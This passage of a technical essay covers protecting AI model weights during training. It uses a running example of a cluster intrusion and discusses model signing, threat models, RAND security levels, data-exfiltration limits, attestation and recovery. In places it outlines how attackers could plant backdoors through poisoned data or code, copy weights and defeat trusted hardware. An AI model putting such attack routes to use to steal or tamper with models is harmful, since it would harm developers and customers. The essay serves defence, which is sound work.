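5. **Which data, code and base models the producer took as sound.** A perfectly secure cluster will still train a backdoor into the model if the dataset contains one. If the statement doesn't mention the inputs, customers may assume that the producer checked them, while the producer may have assumed the same about its suppliers.

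6. **What the verifier must do.** A signature that nobody checks protects nobody. Users of Sigstore also need to know which identity and identity provider to expect, so the producer has to publish both.

7. **What remains of the claim if an assumption fails.** Without this part, people who learn of an intrusion may throw away evidence that is still good, such as the day-61 signature, or go on trusting a guarantee that has gone.

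Naming a product or tool rarely answers these questions. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the OpenSSF signing tool works with Sigstore, self-signed certificates or ordinary key pairs. The statement "We sign our models with the OpenSSF tool" therefore does not specify where the key is.

"We train in a secure cloud" isn't enough either. Similarly, Rescorla and Korver reject the claim that a lower layer will take care of a protocol's security unless the author specifies what that layer is expected to provide. They also warn designers not to rely on a firewall around an internal network, because networks that look disconnected may not be and insiders are already behind the firewall. Both warnings apply to a training cluster.

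Small differences in wording can change the point at which protection is claimed to start. In 2023, Google wrote that signing after training assures users that they have the exact model its trainer *uploaded*. By 2025, Google was describing it as exactly the model the developers *created*, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes it as exactly what its creators *intended*. Only the first wording is safe to use in the running example. The company uploaded the file, but the intruder may have helped to create it, and nobody at the company intended that. A reader who sees only the headline claim will also miss Google's condition about the training infrastructure.

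### Two published threat models

Two methods for protecting models on phones and other devices show how much a threat model can leave open about training.

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, describe a way to ship a model that works properly only with a key. Each layer's weights form a matrix, W. LoREnc uses a standard decomposition to find the few components that contribute most to the matrix, called L, and removes them:

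W̃ = W − L

The device receives the damaged matrix W̃. LoREnc adds the missing part L to the model's adapters, then splits them into a part that it ships and a small part that serves as the restoration key. An authorised device adds W̃ and both adapter parts together and gets the same outputs as the original model, apart from tiny rounding errors.

In tests on an image generator, removing L cut the score for how well pictures matched their captions from 0.267 to 0.118. An attacker who retrained the damaged model on 100,000 examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. With a rival method, 1,000 examples were enough to restore the full score. Ahn and colleagues aim for "practical empirical resistance" and don't claim that recovery is cryptographically impossible.

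In their threat model, Ahn and colleagues assume that the restoration keys are in protected hardware, such as a trusted execution environment, and that the attacker has the encrypted weights and adapters. They exclude direct leaks of the keys and physical side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as power use. That is a reasonably complete account of the threats to the device. But the method also has an "offline protection phase", in which a program takes the original weights and produces the keys, and they don't discuss who might control the machine that runs it. An intruder on that machine gets the weights and the keys. The intruder in the running example doesn't need the keys, because the day-60 checkpoint contains W.

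LoREnc also shows why a statement of security assumptions has to define the properties it names. The paper lists "integrity" as a requirement, but uses the word to mean that authorised users get the same performance as before. A buyer who knows the usual security meaning of "integrity" could easily think that LoREnc detects tampering.

*SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) instead aims to protect business secrets that a user could learn by querying a model many times. For example, a rival could try to use a bank's credit card recommendation app to discover every offer and who gets it. SODA checks queries for suspicious patterns, and it detected hostile use with 89% accuracy in fewer than 50 queries.

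Atrey and colleagues train the model on a server or in the cloud and assume that the training process is "kept distinct" from the user and the attacker. The attacker can query the model without limit but can't inspect the memory of a running program. Their threat model doesn't include attacks on the training server, and they don't say what would happen if someone attacked it.

The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which warns that services often retrain on new user data, so an attacker could bias future versions by sending unusual queries. This would let a device user influence training. The threat model lists two goals for the attacker, both about extracting information, and omits biasing the model.

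| Part of the statement | LoREnc | SODA |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact and property | Weights that are hard to use or recover without a key | Business information that a user could learn from the model's answers |
| Start of protection | After training, in the offline phase | When the model goes onto the device |
| Training side | Silent, including on the machine that creates the keys | Separate from users and the attacker; silent on other intruders |
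| Keys | In protected hardware | Names the cipher for stored files, but not where the key is |
| Data, code and base models | Silent on whether they are sound | Silent on whether they are sound |
| User's duties | Get the keys from a secure environment | Use the service honestly |
| If an assumption fails | Excludes key leaks without giving the consequences | Doesn't give the consequences |

Atrey and colleagues call SODA an "end-to-end" framework for deploying and serving models, which is accurate enough in context. "End-to-end" becomes misleading when someone copies it into a product description without "deploying and serving".

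### Is it fair to fault a method for leaving out training?

This comparison may be unfair to LoREnc and SODA. They aim to protect models on devices, and securing a training cluster is a different job that needs different skills. Few methods would be published if each had to solve every security problem, and engineers routinely combine methods that each solve one. Rescorla and Korver's guide became a standard reference even though its threat model leaves out compromised end systems.

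I think most of this is right... 

A threat model can legitimately exclude a threat if the author states the exclusion and limits the security claim to match. Zhu and colleagues do this for CryptoTensors by putting the key service outside their threat model, and SLSA does it by excluding a compromised build platform. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), which describes a framework for recording how a model was made, lists trusted parties and excluded threats under separate headings and treats the company that runs the training as a possible attacker.

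The precedent in Rescorla and Korver's guide also has limits, because they ask for particular care where compromising one system would compromise everything that depends on it. Their example is a certificate authority, for which they think designers should consider attacks on the system itself, including physical ones. A training cluster is similar, since one intruder there can affect every customer who uses the model. An author can still exclude compromise of the cluster from the threat model, but usual practice is a poor reason for doing so.

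Leaving a threat unmentioned is worse than explicitly excluding it, because readers will make different assumptions about whether it is covered. A specialist who reads that LoREnc works on "post-training weights" will probably realise that it doesn't protect the model during training. Someone who buys a product based on it may not, and one sentence stating the exclusion would be enough to tell them.

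A long list of exclusions can also mislead readers if the main claim isn't narrowed to match. For example, a company might advertise "complete model security" but disclose only on page 40 that this excludes the training cluster.

### A weak claim

Suppose the company in the running example tells customers on day 61 that "the model is protected end to end." Nearly every word of that claim depends on an unstated assumption.

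| Words | Hidden assumption | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| "The model" | The signed file is the only copy that matters | The day-60 checkpoint holds the same weights, unencrypted |
| "is" | The protection was always there | It began on day 61 |
| "protected" | The model is secret, unaltered and genuine | The intruder may have copied it, changed it, or both |
| "end to end" | The first "end" is the start of training | The first "end" is the machine that packaged the file |

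The claim also depends on three unstated assumptions: that nobody can misuse the keys, that the data and code were sound, and that customers check the signature. The company may believe the claim on day 61, since it won't discover the intruder for another two weeks, but customers can't tell from the claim what that discovery means for them.

### A full replacement

Suppose also that the company packaged the model on a separate clean machine. It could replace the weak claim with this statement of about 165 words:

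> This statement covers the package we signed on day 61 (hash attached): encrypted weights, tokenizer and configuration. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the package since then. Without the master key, nobody can read the weights from it. We make no claim about earlier events or other copies. Before signing, we relied on the training cluster, its control plane and storage, the cloud operator, everyone who could change the run, and the packaging machine. We assumed the data, code and libraries were sound, and we used no base model. The signing key is in a hardware device that accepts requests only from the packaging machine. A key service releases the master key only to customers' approved machines. Customers must check the signature with the public key in their contract and secure the machines that decrypt the weights. If an attacker compromised anything we relied on, they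 may have altered or copied the weights. If someone misuses a key, the guarantee that depends on it no longer holds.

To test the statement, the company can make one assumption false at a time and see what is left.

| What goes wrong | What still holds | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder controlled the cluster, its storage or an account that could change the run | Every claim about the package | Any assurance that the weights are sound or secret |
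| An intruder controlled the packaging machine | The signature still reveals later changes | The same assurance, and possibly the secrecy of the package itself |
| The data, code or a library was malicious | Every claim about the package | Any assurance that the model has no backdoor |
| Someone misused the signing key | The encryption, and the attached hash | The ability to rely on a valid signature alone |
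| The key service gave the master key to the wrong machine | The signature | The secrecy of the weights in every copy of the package |
| A customer skipped the signature check | The encryption | That customer's protection against a substituted package |
| An intruder controlled a customer's machine | The signature, for other customers | The secrecy of the weights, for everyone |

The statement "Without the master key, nobody can read the weights" fails the test. The packaging machine creates a separate key for each tensor, so an intruder on that machine could copy those keys and later read the package without the master key. Changing "the master key" to "a decryption key" fixes the statement.

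The attached hash matters if an attacker misuses the signing key to sign a different package, because an ordinary signature has no trustworthy date that would expose the substitution. Customers who compare the hash can still recognise the day-61 package, provided they got the statement from somewhere the attacker couldn't change.

If the problem lies in the cluster or the training data, every claim about the package is still true, because the company never claimed that the weights were sound. The statement can therefore be entirely true even when nobody should use the model. A customer who needs assurance about the weights has to ask for evidence about the machines, people and inputs named in the statement's second paragraph.

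The first row of the table describes what happened in the running example. On day 75, customers who have the full statement can see that the intruder may have altered or copied the weights, and that a valid signature doesn't rule out either. Customers who have only the phrase "protected end to end" will have to ask whether either could have happened.

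## Securing the production environment where artefact protection ends

In its full statement to customers, the company in the running example lists what it relied on before day 61, including the training cluster, the cloud operator and everyone who could change the run. A better signature wouldn't shorten that list. This suggests, as a working rule, that a file-level method should be judged only on what happens after its protection starts, and that any assumption it makes about earlier events becomes a requirement on the production environment.

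Under this rule, the intruder who changed the weights on day 50 broke the requirement that nobody alters them before day 61, but the day-61 signature didn't fail. Somebody should have been responsible for meeting that requirement. On a rented cluster, it is easy for nobody to take that responsibility. The company may think the cloud provider looks after the machines, while the provider thinks its customer looks after whatever runs on them.

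### Giving each assumption an owner

The table assigns each assumption to a control and an owner. The verifier is whoever checks the evidence, usually a customer or an auditor.

| What the file-level method assumes | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody copied the weights before encryption | Narrow access rights, encrypted checkpoints, limits on outgoing data | Producer; the cloud provider enforces the network limit |
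| Nobody altered the weights in memory | Isolated jobs, trusted execution environments | Producer; the cloud provider supplies the hardware |
| The job ran the code that the team approved | Two-person approval, build records | Producer |
| Libraries, datasets and base models were sound | Vetting before use, fixed versions | Producer |
| Nobody misused the scheduler or control plane | Separate administrator accounts, logs kept elsewhere | Whoever runs it |
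| The layer beneath the rented machines was sound | Signed evidence of what started there | Cloud provider; the producer checks it |
| Nobody tampered with the hardware | Guards, inspections, control of repairs | Cloud provider |
| Only approved models got a signature | A separate signing machine | Producer |
| Somebody checks the signature and the records | Published identities and expected values | Verifier; the producer publishes them |

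The cloud provider's tasks belong in the contract. The producer still has to decide whether the provider's evidence is good enough, because customers get the model from the producer and may never deal with the provider. A company that owns its cluster takes on the provider's tasks as well.

### What the ordinary controls limit

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access its work requires. In the running example, the training job's account could read and overwrite every checkpoint in storage, although the job only needed to add new checkpoints and read the latest one after a failure. With those narrower rights, the intruder who arrived on day 40 could not have used the account to copy or change most of the checkpoints from the first 39 days. The intruder could still have reached the weights in the nodes' memory, because the job has to use them.

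*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) suggests access limits for a company that wants to withstand organised criminals and its own insiders. At most 100 people should be able to run arbitrary code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Permissions should also expire unless someone renews them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people have access, perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

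Two-person approval limits what one engineer, or someone who has stolen that engineer's account, can do. RAND warns that it works only if nobody can get around it, for example with a "force submit" option or by editing the files directly. An attacker who controls two employees' laptops can also propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. Against stronger attackers, RAND calls for a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that gives access to the weights takes effect, so that other people have time to see it.

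A company could apply the same delay to its training code, but engineers watching an expensive run go wrong won't want to wait a day. If the company allows emergency changes, it should record them and have someone review them afterwards. Neither approval nor delay would have stopped the intruder in the running example from editing weights in memory, because that involves no code change to review.

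Vetting dependencies limits the harm from malicious libraries. SLSA's *Current activities* describes a draft track for this with three levels. At level 1, the platform records the identity of each library it takes in. At level 2, libraries and their dependencies arrive through a controlled route, and the platform signs a record of its checks. At level 3, nobody can bypass the route, and a hostile library can't reach the system that signs the records. The track leaves the choice of scans and blocklists to the company, so a record could be accurate even if the company's checks were very weak.

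Vetting software is especially hard in machine learning. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, and that securing or replacing them would take a great deal of work. Most companies will have to settle for pinning the versions they use and reviewing updates before installing them.

Isolating jobs limits how far an attacker can get from the first machine they compromise. At Hugging Face, a malicious dataset let an attacker move from one worker to several clusters, so a training company should process outside datasets on machines that have no credentials for the training run. RAND goes further and recommends that machines holding weights not run less secure software or be shared with other organisations. But isolation can't protect a job from malicious code inside it.

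A separate signing machine keeps the key off the training cluster, but it will still sign a bad model. The company could therefore require a second person to match each signing request to a finished training run.

All of these controls can fail without anyone noticing. RAND recommends keeping a read-only reference copy (a "gold image") of the software that protects the weights, and frequently comparing the running software with it. An intruder with root could make a program on the node report a match, so the comparison shouldn't depend on software that the node controls. RAND also suggests sending logs over a one-way hardware link to a separate network, which would have preserved the records that the intruder in the running example could edit. Another suggestion is to use decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when someone opens it, though many experts think decoys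 don't work.

### How much a limit on outgoing data achieves

Limits on outgoing data are unusual among these controls because a company can calculate roughly what they achieve. The final weights in the running example take up 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the minimum time to copy them:

1.12 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

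1.12 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours

Cutting the connection from 1 gigabit to 10 megabits per second gives the company's security staff a day to notice the theft instead of minutes. It doesn't prevent theft by an intruder who stays for weeks. In 35 days at the lower speed, the intruder could send out 3.8 terabytes, enough for 27 copies of the model.

RAND advises companies to assume that an attacker will store each weight in only four bits, because models still work fairly well at that precision. That would shrink the file to 35 gigabytes.

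| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 140 GB | Time for a four-bit copy (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 130 days | 32 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (an example from RAND) | 40 years | 10 years |

At 100 kilobits per second, the intruder would have had barely enough time to send a four-bit copy of an early checkpoint before day 75, but not the final weights, which were only 15 days old by then. RAND recommends a further margin, treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, because even part of it might be useful to a thief.

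RAND's stricter limits are annual. To withstand the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, all connections together should carry no more than about 5% of the size of the weights per year. Hardware should enforce this limit, for example with deliberately slow cables. For the running example, 5% is 7 gigabytes a year, or 19 megabytes a day. The Apertus run took about 12,000 training steps a day. At that pace, the limit allows nearly 400 four-byte numbers per step. Engineers could follow the loss and some basic health readings from outside, but not detailed logs from thousands of GPUs.

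At that rate, the company would need 20 years to transfer its own finished model out. The release therefore needs a separate route, and RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each authorised copy. Checkpoint storage must also be inside the limit, because it receives 980 gigabytes a day.

Some of RAND's other figures are too generous for a model of this size. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for a researcher, with perhaps 50 such accounts, and even its strictest level allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network. Those limits may be reasonable for the models of a terabyte or more that RAND had in mind, but a four-bit copy of the model in the running example would fit within a single month's allowance. A company should set its limits as a share of its own model's size.

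No practical limit on outgoing data would stop an attacker from sending out a signing key. Even at 7 gigabytes a year, a 256-bit key takes less than a second to send. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and cheap and others ineffective and very harmful to normal work.

### Matching controls to attackers

RAND organises its recommendations into five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts and estimated how feasible 38 ways of stealing weights would be for each class of attacker.

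| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, outside security tests |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two-person approval, gold images |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Output limits in hardware, trusted execution environments, level 3 SLSA build records for all software |
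| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody working alone with the system |

The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If a test breaks one layer, RAND counts that as a failure of the whole system.

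For the running example, the most important distinction is between levels 2 and 3, because level 2 doesn't cover insiders. A company that worries about its own engineers should start at level 3. That is expensive, because RAND expects a level 3 security team to have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. At level 4, it expects about 100 people. RAND also suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet level 4's requirements for isolating the weights, so a company that rents an ordinary cluster probably can't get beyond level 3 without a special arrangement.

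The levels describe protection against theft only, and RAND explicitly leaves model integrity out of scope. Two-person approval and gold images also help against tampering, but restricted interfaces and output limits mainly guard against copying. A company could meet every item on the level 4 list and still be unable to explain well how it would notice altered weights. It should write "level 4 against theft" in its threat model and assess integrity separately.

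The levels are also less settled than the table suggests. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Their views on the top two ranged from thinking that level 3 measures would stop everyone to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND says the lists are for calibration and aren't a compliance standard.

RAND corrected and slightly expanded the report in June 2024, and in July 2026 it applied the same approach to the methods that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for protecting these methods. Someone can pass on such a method in a short conversation or a few lines of code, so limits on outgoing data are almost useless for protecting it. The main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. A threat model that lists training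 code among its assets should consider the newer levels, but they don't replace the ones for weights.

RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a standard for it, with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. The first version concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware purchases, so that level 5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029.

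### What official guidance asks

In the United States, NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, and it plans one for AI developers. The overlays cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, including their training data, model weights and configuration settings. They are therefore a better starting point than RAND's levels for a company worried about tampering.

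The AI-specific overlays won't be enough alone. NIST's draft outline for predictive AI (2026) assumes that the organisation already has ordinary security policies and NIST's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that well-run basic infrastructure is important.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its security commitments apply only to providers of the most capable models. Under these commitments, providers state which attackers their security should withstand, including outsiders and insiders. The code's measures for unreleased weights include recording where the weights are, encrypting them and restricting access. Much as in RAND's approach, providers choose which attackers to defend against before they choose controls. The company in the running example may well fall below the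 threshold for these commitments, but it could still use the list of measures.

A company can follow all of this guidance and still have only its own word to offer customers as proof. For customers to rely less on that word, the company's machines have to produce records that outsiders can check.

### The draft levels for build environments

SLSA's build levels cover evidence about how a platform made an artefact, but they depend on the platform being sound. SLSA's draft *Build Environment track* is meant to fill this gap with evidence about the machines that run builds. It starts from the build image, the template from which a platform creates a machine for a job. The image contains the operating system, the installed packages and the build agent, which runs the job and communicates with the control plane.

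**Level 1** requires a signed record of how the build image was made, which the platform must check before using the image. This check detects an image that has been replaced in a shared registry. An attacker tried a similar substitution inside OpenAI, with a container image stored under a trusted name. Level 1 still requires trust in the whole platform and the underlying cloud provider, since either could start something other than the checked image.

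**Level 2** adds evidence of what software the machine started. During startup, the cloud provider's software computes and signs hashes of components such as the operating system's kernel, the build agent and the main file system. The control plane compares these hashes with known good values before sending the job. The build agent then ties the result to that job, so nobody can present another machine's evidence. Level 2 can expose an attacker who uses stolen platform credentials to start a machine from the wrong image. It still requires complete trust in the cloud provider, because the provider's software computes the hashes.

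**Level 3** moves the source of the evidence into hardware. A chip measures and signs the state of the provider's own software, so a verifier can detect a modified host. According to the draft, reaching this level in practice requires a confidential virtual machine, a rented machine whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the host from reading it. Level 3 still requires trust in the hardware, the control plane and all the software in the image, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels.

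The table applies the levels to several ways an intruder might have gained root access to the six training nodes or read their memory.

| The intruder's route | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the build image in a registry | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Start the nodes from another image, with stolen platform credentials | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Reach into running nodes, with the cloud provider's credentials | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented, with a confidential virtual machine |
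| Take over a running job through a malicious dataset | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Attach a device to the server's memory | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The malicious dataset is probably the most worrying route for a training company. The draft states that malicious software with high privileges inside the build environment might be able to get around the track's protections.

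The draft isn't entirely consistent. It says level 2 deals with tampering through the control plane, but also that the control plane remains trusted at levels 2 and 3 because it checks the evidence. A proposed rewrite of SLSA's *Build Environment track* resolves this by listing the control plane and the build agent as trusted at every level. The draft also says level 3 gives evidence of continuous integrity for the machine's whole lifetime, but the requirements for that level concern the machine's state before the job starts. It mentions integrity checks during a build as a possible level 4. Buyers can't assume that "level 3" means encrypted memory, because the wording of the requirement would accept a simpler measuring chip.

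No company can yet claim a settled level in SLSA's Build Environment track, because the track is still a working draft whose requirements may change significantly. SLSA (2025) presented a new track for source code as the major addition in version 1.2, the current version. The Build Environment draft doesn't cover bare-metal machines, which run jobs directly without a virtual machine, and its section on builds spread over several machines contains only a heading and a "TODO". Large training runs are always spread over many machines. With four GPUs per node, a run on 4,096 GPUs would need evidence from 1,024 nodes at every start.

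A company can use the draft now as a list of questions for its cloud provider, such as who measures the machines, who signs the result and who decides which values are good.

### How remote attestation works during training

Remote attestation is the process by which a machine proves to another party which software it started with. Combined with a trusted execution environment, it can decide whether a training node gets access to the model at all. A typical arrangement works like this:

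1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware records hashes of the software it loads.
2. A checking service outside the cluster sends a fresh random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old answer.
3. The machine returns the hashes and the random number, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The service checks the signature and compares the hashes with known good values.
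5. If everything matches, the service sends the key for the latest checkpoint in a form that only the protected environment can read.

An intruder with root on the host when the job restarts, but without control of the protected environment, now sees only encrypted memory instead of the decrypted checkpoint or its key. The company still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever decides which hashes are good.

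RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this technology, often called confidential computing, was a sensible next step for protecting weights. RAND's conditions are that the hardware should resist physical attacks, the key for the weights should never leave the protected environment, and only audited, signed code should run there, with the model's answers as its only output. The last condition suits a finished model that answers questions, but a training job has to save checkpoints and exchange data with other machines, and its code changes often. A training company therefore needs a longer list of permitted outputs and a new set of known-good hashes after each approved code change.

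### From Plinius to Atlas

Training inside a trusted execution environment predates the current interest in large models. In *Plinius*, Yuhala, Felber and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers inside Intel SGX enclaves, which are protected areas of memory. They assume an attacker who controls the operating system and has physical access to the machine but can't open the processor.

Plinius keeps an encrypted copy of the model in persistent memory, which keeps its contents without power, and updates the copy as training proceeds. After a crash, the enclave decrypts the copy and resumes training from it, so no unencrypted checkpoint exists outside the enclave. In the running example, this would have prevented an intruder who could reach only the storage or the host from reading any of the sixty checkpoints.

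Saving a model this way was 3.2 times faster than saving it to disk, and restoring it was 3.7 times faster. Those figures compare two ways of saving a protected model, so they don't measure how much slower protected training is than ordinary training. No machine on sale in October 2020 had both SGX and persistent memory. Another set of tests used real SGX hardware with emulated persistent memory.

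The main obstacle was size, because the processors of the time left 93.5 megabytes of protected memory for enclaves, and the final weights in the running example are about 1,500 times as large. An enclave could swap data in and out of ordinary memory, but doing so slowed it down. Yuhala and colleagues also assumed that the code in the enclave was correct and wouldn't deliberately leak its keys, and they excluded side-channel attacks.

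Newer hardware protects whole virtual machines, which removes the small memory limit. Atlas, the framework for recording how a model was made, uses Intel TDX, one such system. Atlas's threat model describes an attacker who wants a trusted service to put a legitimate signature on a tampered model, which is almost exactly what happened in the running example.

In Atlas, a program at the cloud provider hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage of the work. Each stage runs in a trusted execution environment. When a stage finishes, the program signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the machine's state with a key generated inside that environment. The record also contains the hash of each input's own record, if that input passed its checks. A verifier can therefore follow the records back from the finished model to the original data and detect a missing or reordered stage.

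Spoczynski and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning BERT, a small and widely used language model, and when adapting BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They used versions of the reranker built on two models with about 2 billion parameters each. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, and most of the extra time went on producing the records. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

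These tests were preliminary, and the paper leaves more extensive measurements for later. Fine-tuning a small model is also much easier to protect than training a 70-billion-parameter model for 60 days on a large cluster. Spoczynski and colleagues identify GPU attestation as a gap and note that older supercomputing systems often can't monitor jobs in enough detail.

### Confidential GPUs

Most training happens on GPUs, so protecting only the main processor leaves the weights exposed there. Some recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protected environment to the GPU. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology immature and possibly not ready for production use, and noted that the GPU versions didn't protect against physical attacks.

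The slowdown depends heavily on how much data leaves the chip, because the system must encrypt that data on one side and decrypt it on the other. A finished model on a single GPU sends out little more than text, so the slowdown can be small. Training across many GPUs is a much harder case because they exchange large amounts of data at every step. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a system that fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in Intel's environments with less than 10% overhead, but that figure is for CPUs, and a company can't assume it applies to a GPU cluster. Before committing to a 60-day run, the company should time a few hundred steps of its own job on several nodes, with the protection on and off. A 10% slowdown would add six days to the run.

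### Attacks with physical access

In the autumn of 2025, several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections in Intel's and AMD's processors. The teams placed inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory to observe or manipulate the encrypted data passing through. One attack, TEE.fail, extracted the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. With those keys, the researchers could forge evidence that a machine was genuine and protected, and they showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

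Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. SLSA and Atlas also exclude physical attacks, so a company that relies on attestation can easily find that none of the documents it depends on covers them. This exclusion matters mainly because an attacker who extracts a key from their own machine may be able to use it to impersonate a protected machine from anywhere, without opening a server in the company's data centre.

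The checking service should therefore accept only the individual chips that the cloud provider has registered as being in the right building. The provider also has to control who can open the servers, including during repairs. These measures require some of the trust in the provider that attestation was supposed to remove, and the contract should state that dependence.

### What attestation doesn't show

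Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is harmless. If an engineer merges a malicious loss function and the company builds its training image from that code, the hashes of the malicious image become the known-good values. Every node will then pass attestation, and the job will plant a backdoor even though the protected environment keeps the cloud provider from interfering.

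Software can also change after it starts. If a dataset exploits a weakness in the program that loads it, the attacker's code runs inside the protected environment with the same access to the weights as the real job. The earlier measurement remains correct, and the encrypted memory now hides the attacker's code from anyone inspecting the machine from outside.

The same limit applies to data. Atlas can record the hash of each dataset, so a verifier can confirm that the job used the approved one. This check will still pass if the approved dataset was poisoned.

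## Deciding what to keep after a suspected compromise

On day 75, the company in the running example learns that an intruder has had root access to six of its training nodes since day 40. The company has already saved sixty checkpoints, released a signed model to customers, and used that model to produce adapters, smaller versions and test results. It could ship a backdoor if it keeps all of this, but discarding it all would waste the whole run.

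### The order of work

The company should start by disconnecting the six nodes and copying their memory and disks, since wiping them straight away would destroy evidence. It should also revoke the credentials that were on them.

Investigators next need to date the intrusion, because the date determines which artefacts are suspect. The first date they find may be too late, as it was at Hugging Face, so they should keep looking for earlier traces, mainly in logs kept off the nodes. They also need to know how the intruder got in. If it was through a malicious dataset or library, repeating a run that loads it will let the intruder back in.

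The company can then list every artefact made or handled after that date. The list includes the last 21 checkpoints, the released file and everything derived from that file, all of which were made after the date. It also includes the first 39 checkpoints, which are older but which the intruder could have overwritten.

The day-61 signature will still pass the check on every customer's machine, so to withdraw it the company has to publish a list of hashes to reject, and customers' programs have to consult that list. Revoking a short-lived signing certificate doesn't help because it will have expired long ago. If the intruder could have used the signing identity, the company should replace it and reject every signature without a trusted timestamp from before day 40. In the running example the intruder apparently couldn't, so the company can keep the key and withdraw only the day-61 signature,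 though it should save that signature as evidence.

The company should rebuild the machines only after that, using images whose hashes it kept elsewhere, and then issue new credentials to them. It should rebuild the whole cluster unless it has good evidence that the intruder never reached the scheduler. It should judge the models last, because it can't trust the results of a check that runs on a compromised machine.

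### Secrecy and integrity need separate decisions

| Artefact | Is it still secret? | Is it unaltered? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from days 1 to 39 | Assume not, if they were still in storage | Yes, if they match hashes recorded elsewhere before day 40 | Restart from the latest good one |
| Checkpoints from days 40 to 60 | Assume not | Unknown | Keep as evidence, but build nothing on them |
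| The package signed on day 61 | The package is, but its weights may not be | Unchanged since day 61, unknown before | Withdraw it and keep a copy |
| Adapters and quantized versions | Assume not, if the intruder could read them | Unknown | Make them again from the new model |
| Test results since day 40 | Rarely matters | Unknown | Repeat the tests |

The company can't make a copied model secret again. Training a replacement doesn't help much, because a model trained on the same data will have roughly the same abilities, so the thief's copy will be nearly as useful as before. Repeating part of the run is therefore worthwhile only if the company doubts the integrity of the weights. If good evidence showed that the intruder could read the checkpoints but change nothing, the company could keep using the model and plan as though a rival had it.

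A company that publishes its weights loses no secrecy when someone copies the final checkpoint, but it needs to know whether someone changed the checkpoint just as much as a company that keeps its weights private.

### Going back to day 39

Suppose the company recorded the hash of the day-39 checkpoint outside the cluster before day 40, for example in a public signature log. The intruder could write to checkpoint storage for five weeks, but if the file there still matches the hash, nobody has changed it. Training can resume from that file on the rebuilt machines. The company repeats days 40 to 60, which is 35% of the 60-day run.

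To resume training, the company needs the full 980-gigabyte checkpoint, with the optimizer state and the position in the training data. It cannot recover the file from its hash. If the intruder deleted or altered the only copy, the company has to go back to the latest earlier checkpoint that it can still find and verify.

If the company stored the hash inside the cluster, the intruder could have replaced both the checkpoint and the hash. The company would need another copy that the intruder couldn't reach, such as a backup under a separate account. If the latest one is from day 30, the company repeats 30 days of training. If there is none, it repeats all 60.

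Teams can easily save checkpoints elsewhere but forget the training records. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on training a Tamil language model, describes a run of about 149 hours on a rented node. A program copied the checkpoints off the node, but the step-by-step measurements, validation records and logs existed only on the node until the main stage of training ended, so an intruder with root access could have rewritten all of those records.

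If the date of the intrusion is uncertain, a matching hash doesn't prove that a checkpoint is clean. A hash recorded on day 39 shows only that the file hasn't changed since then, so if the intruder arrived on day 33, the checkpoint may already have been bad when it was hashed. Suppose investigators think there is an 80% chance that the intruder arrived on day 40 or later, a 15% chance that it was between days 31 and 39, and a 5% chance that it was earlier. Resuming from day 39 leaves a 20% chance that the intruder was present before the checkpoint. Resuming from day 30 cuts that chance to 5% but means repeating nine more days of training. I would accept the extra nine days for a model that many customers will build on.

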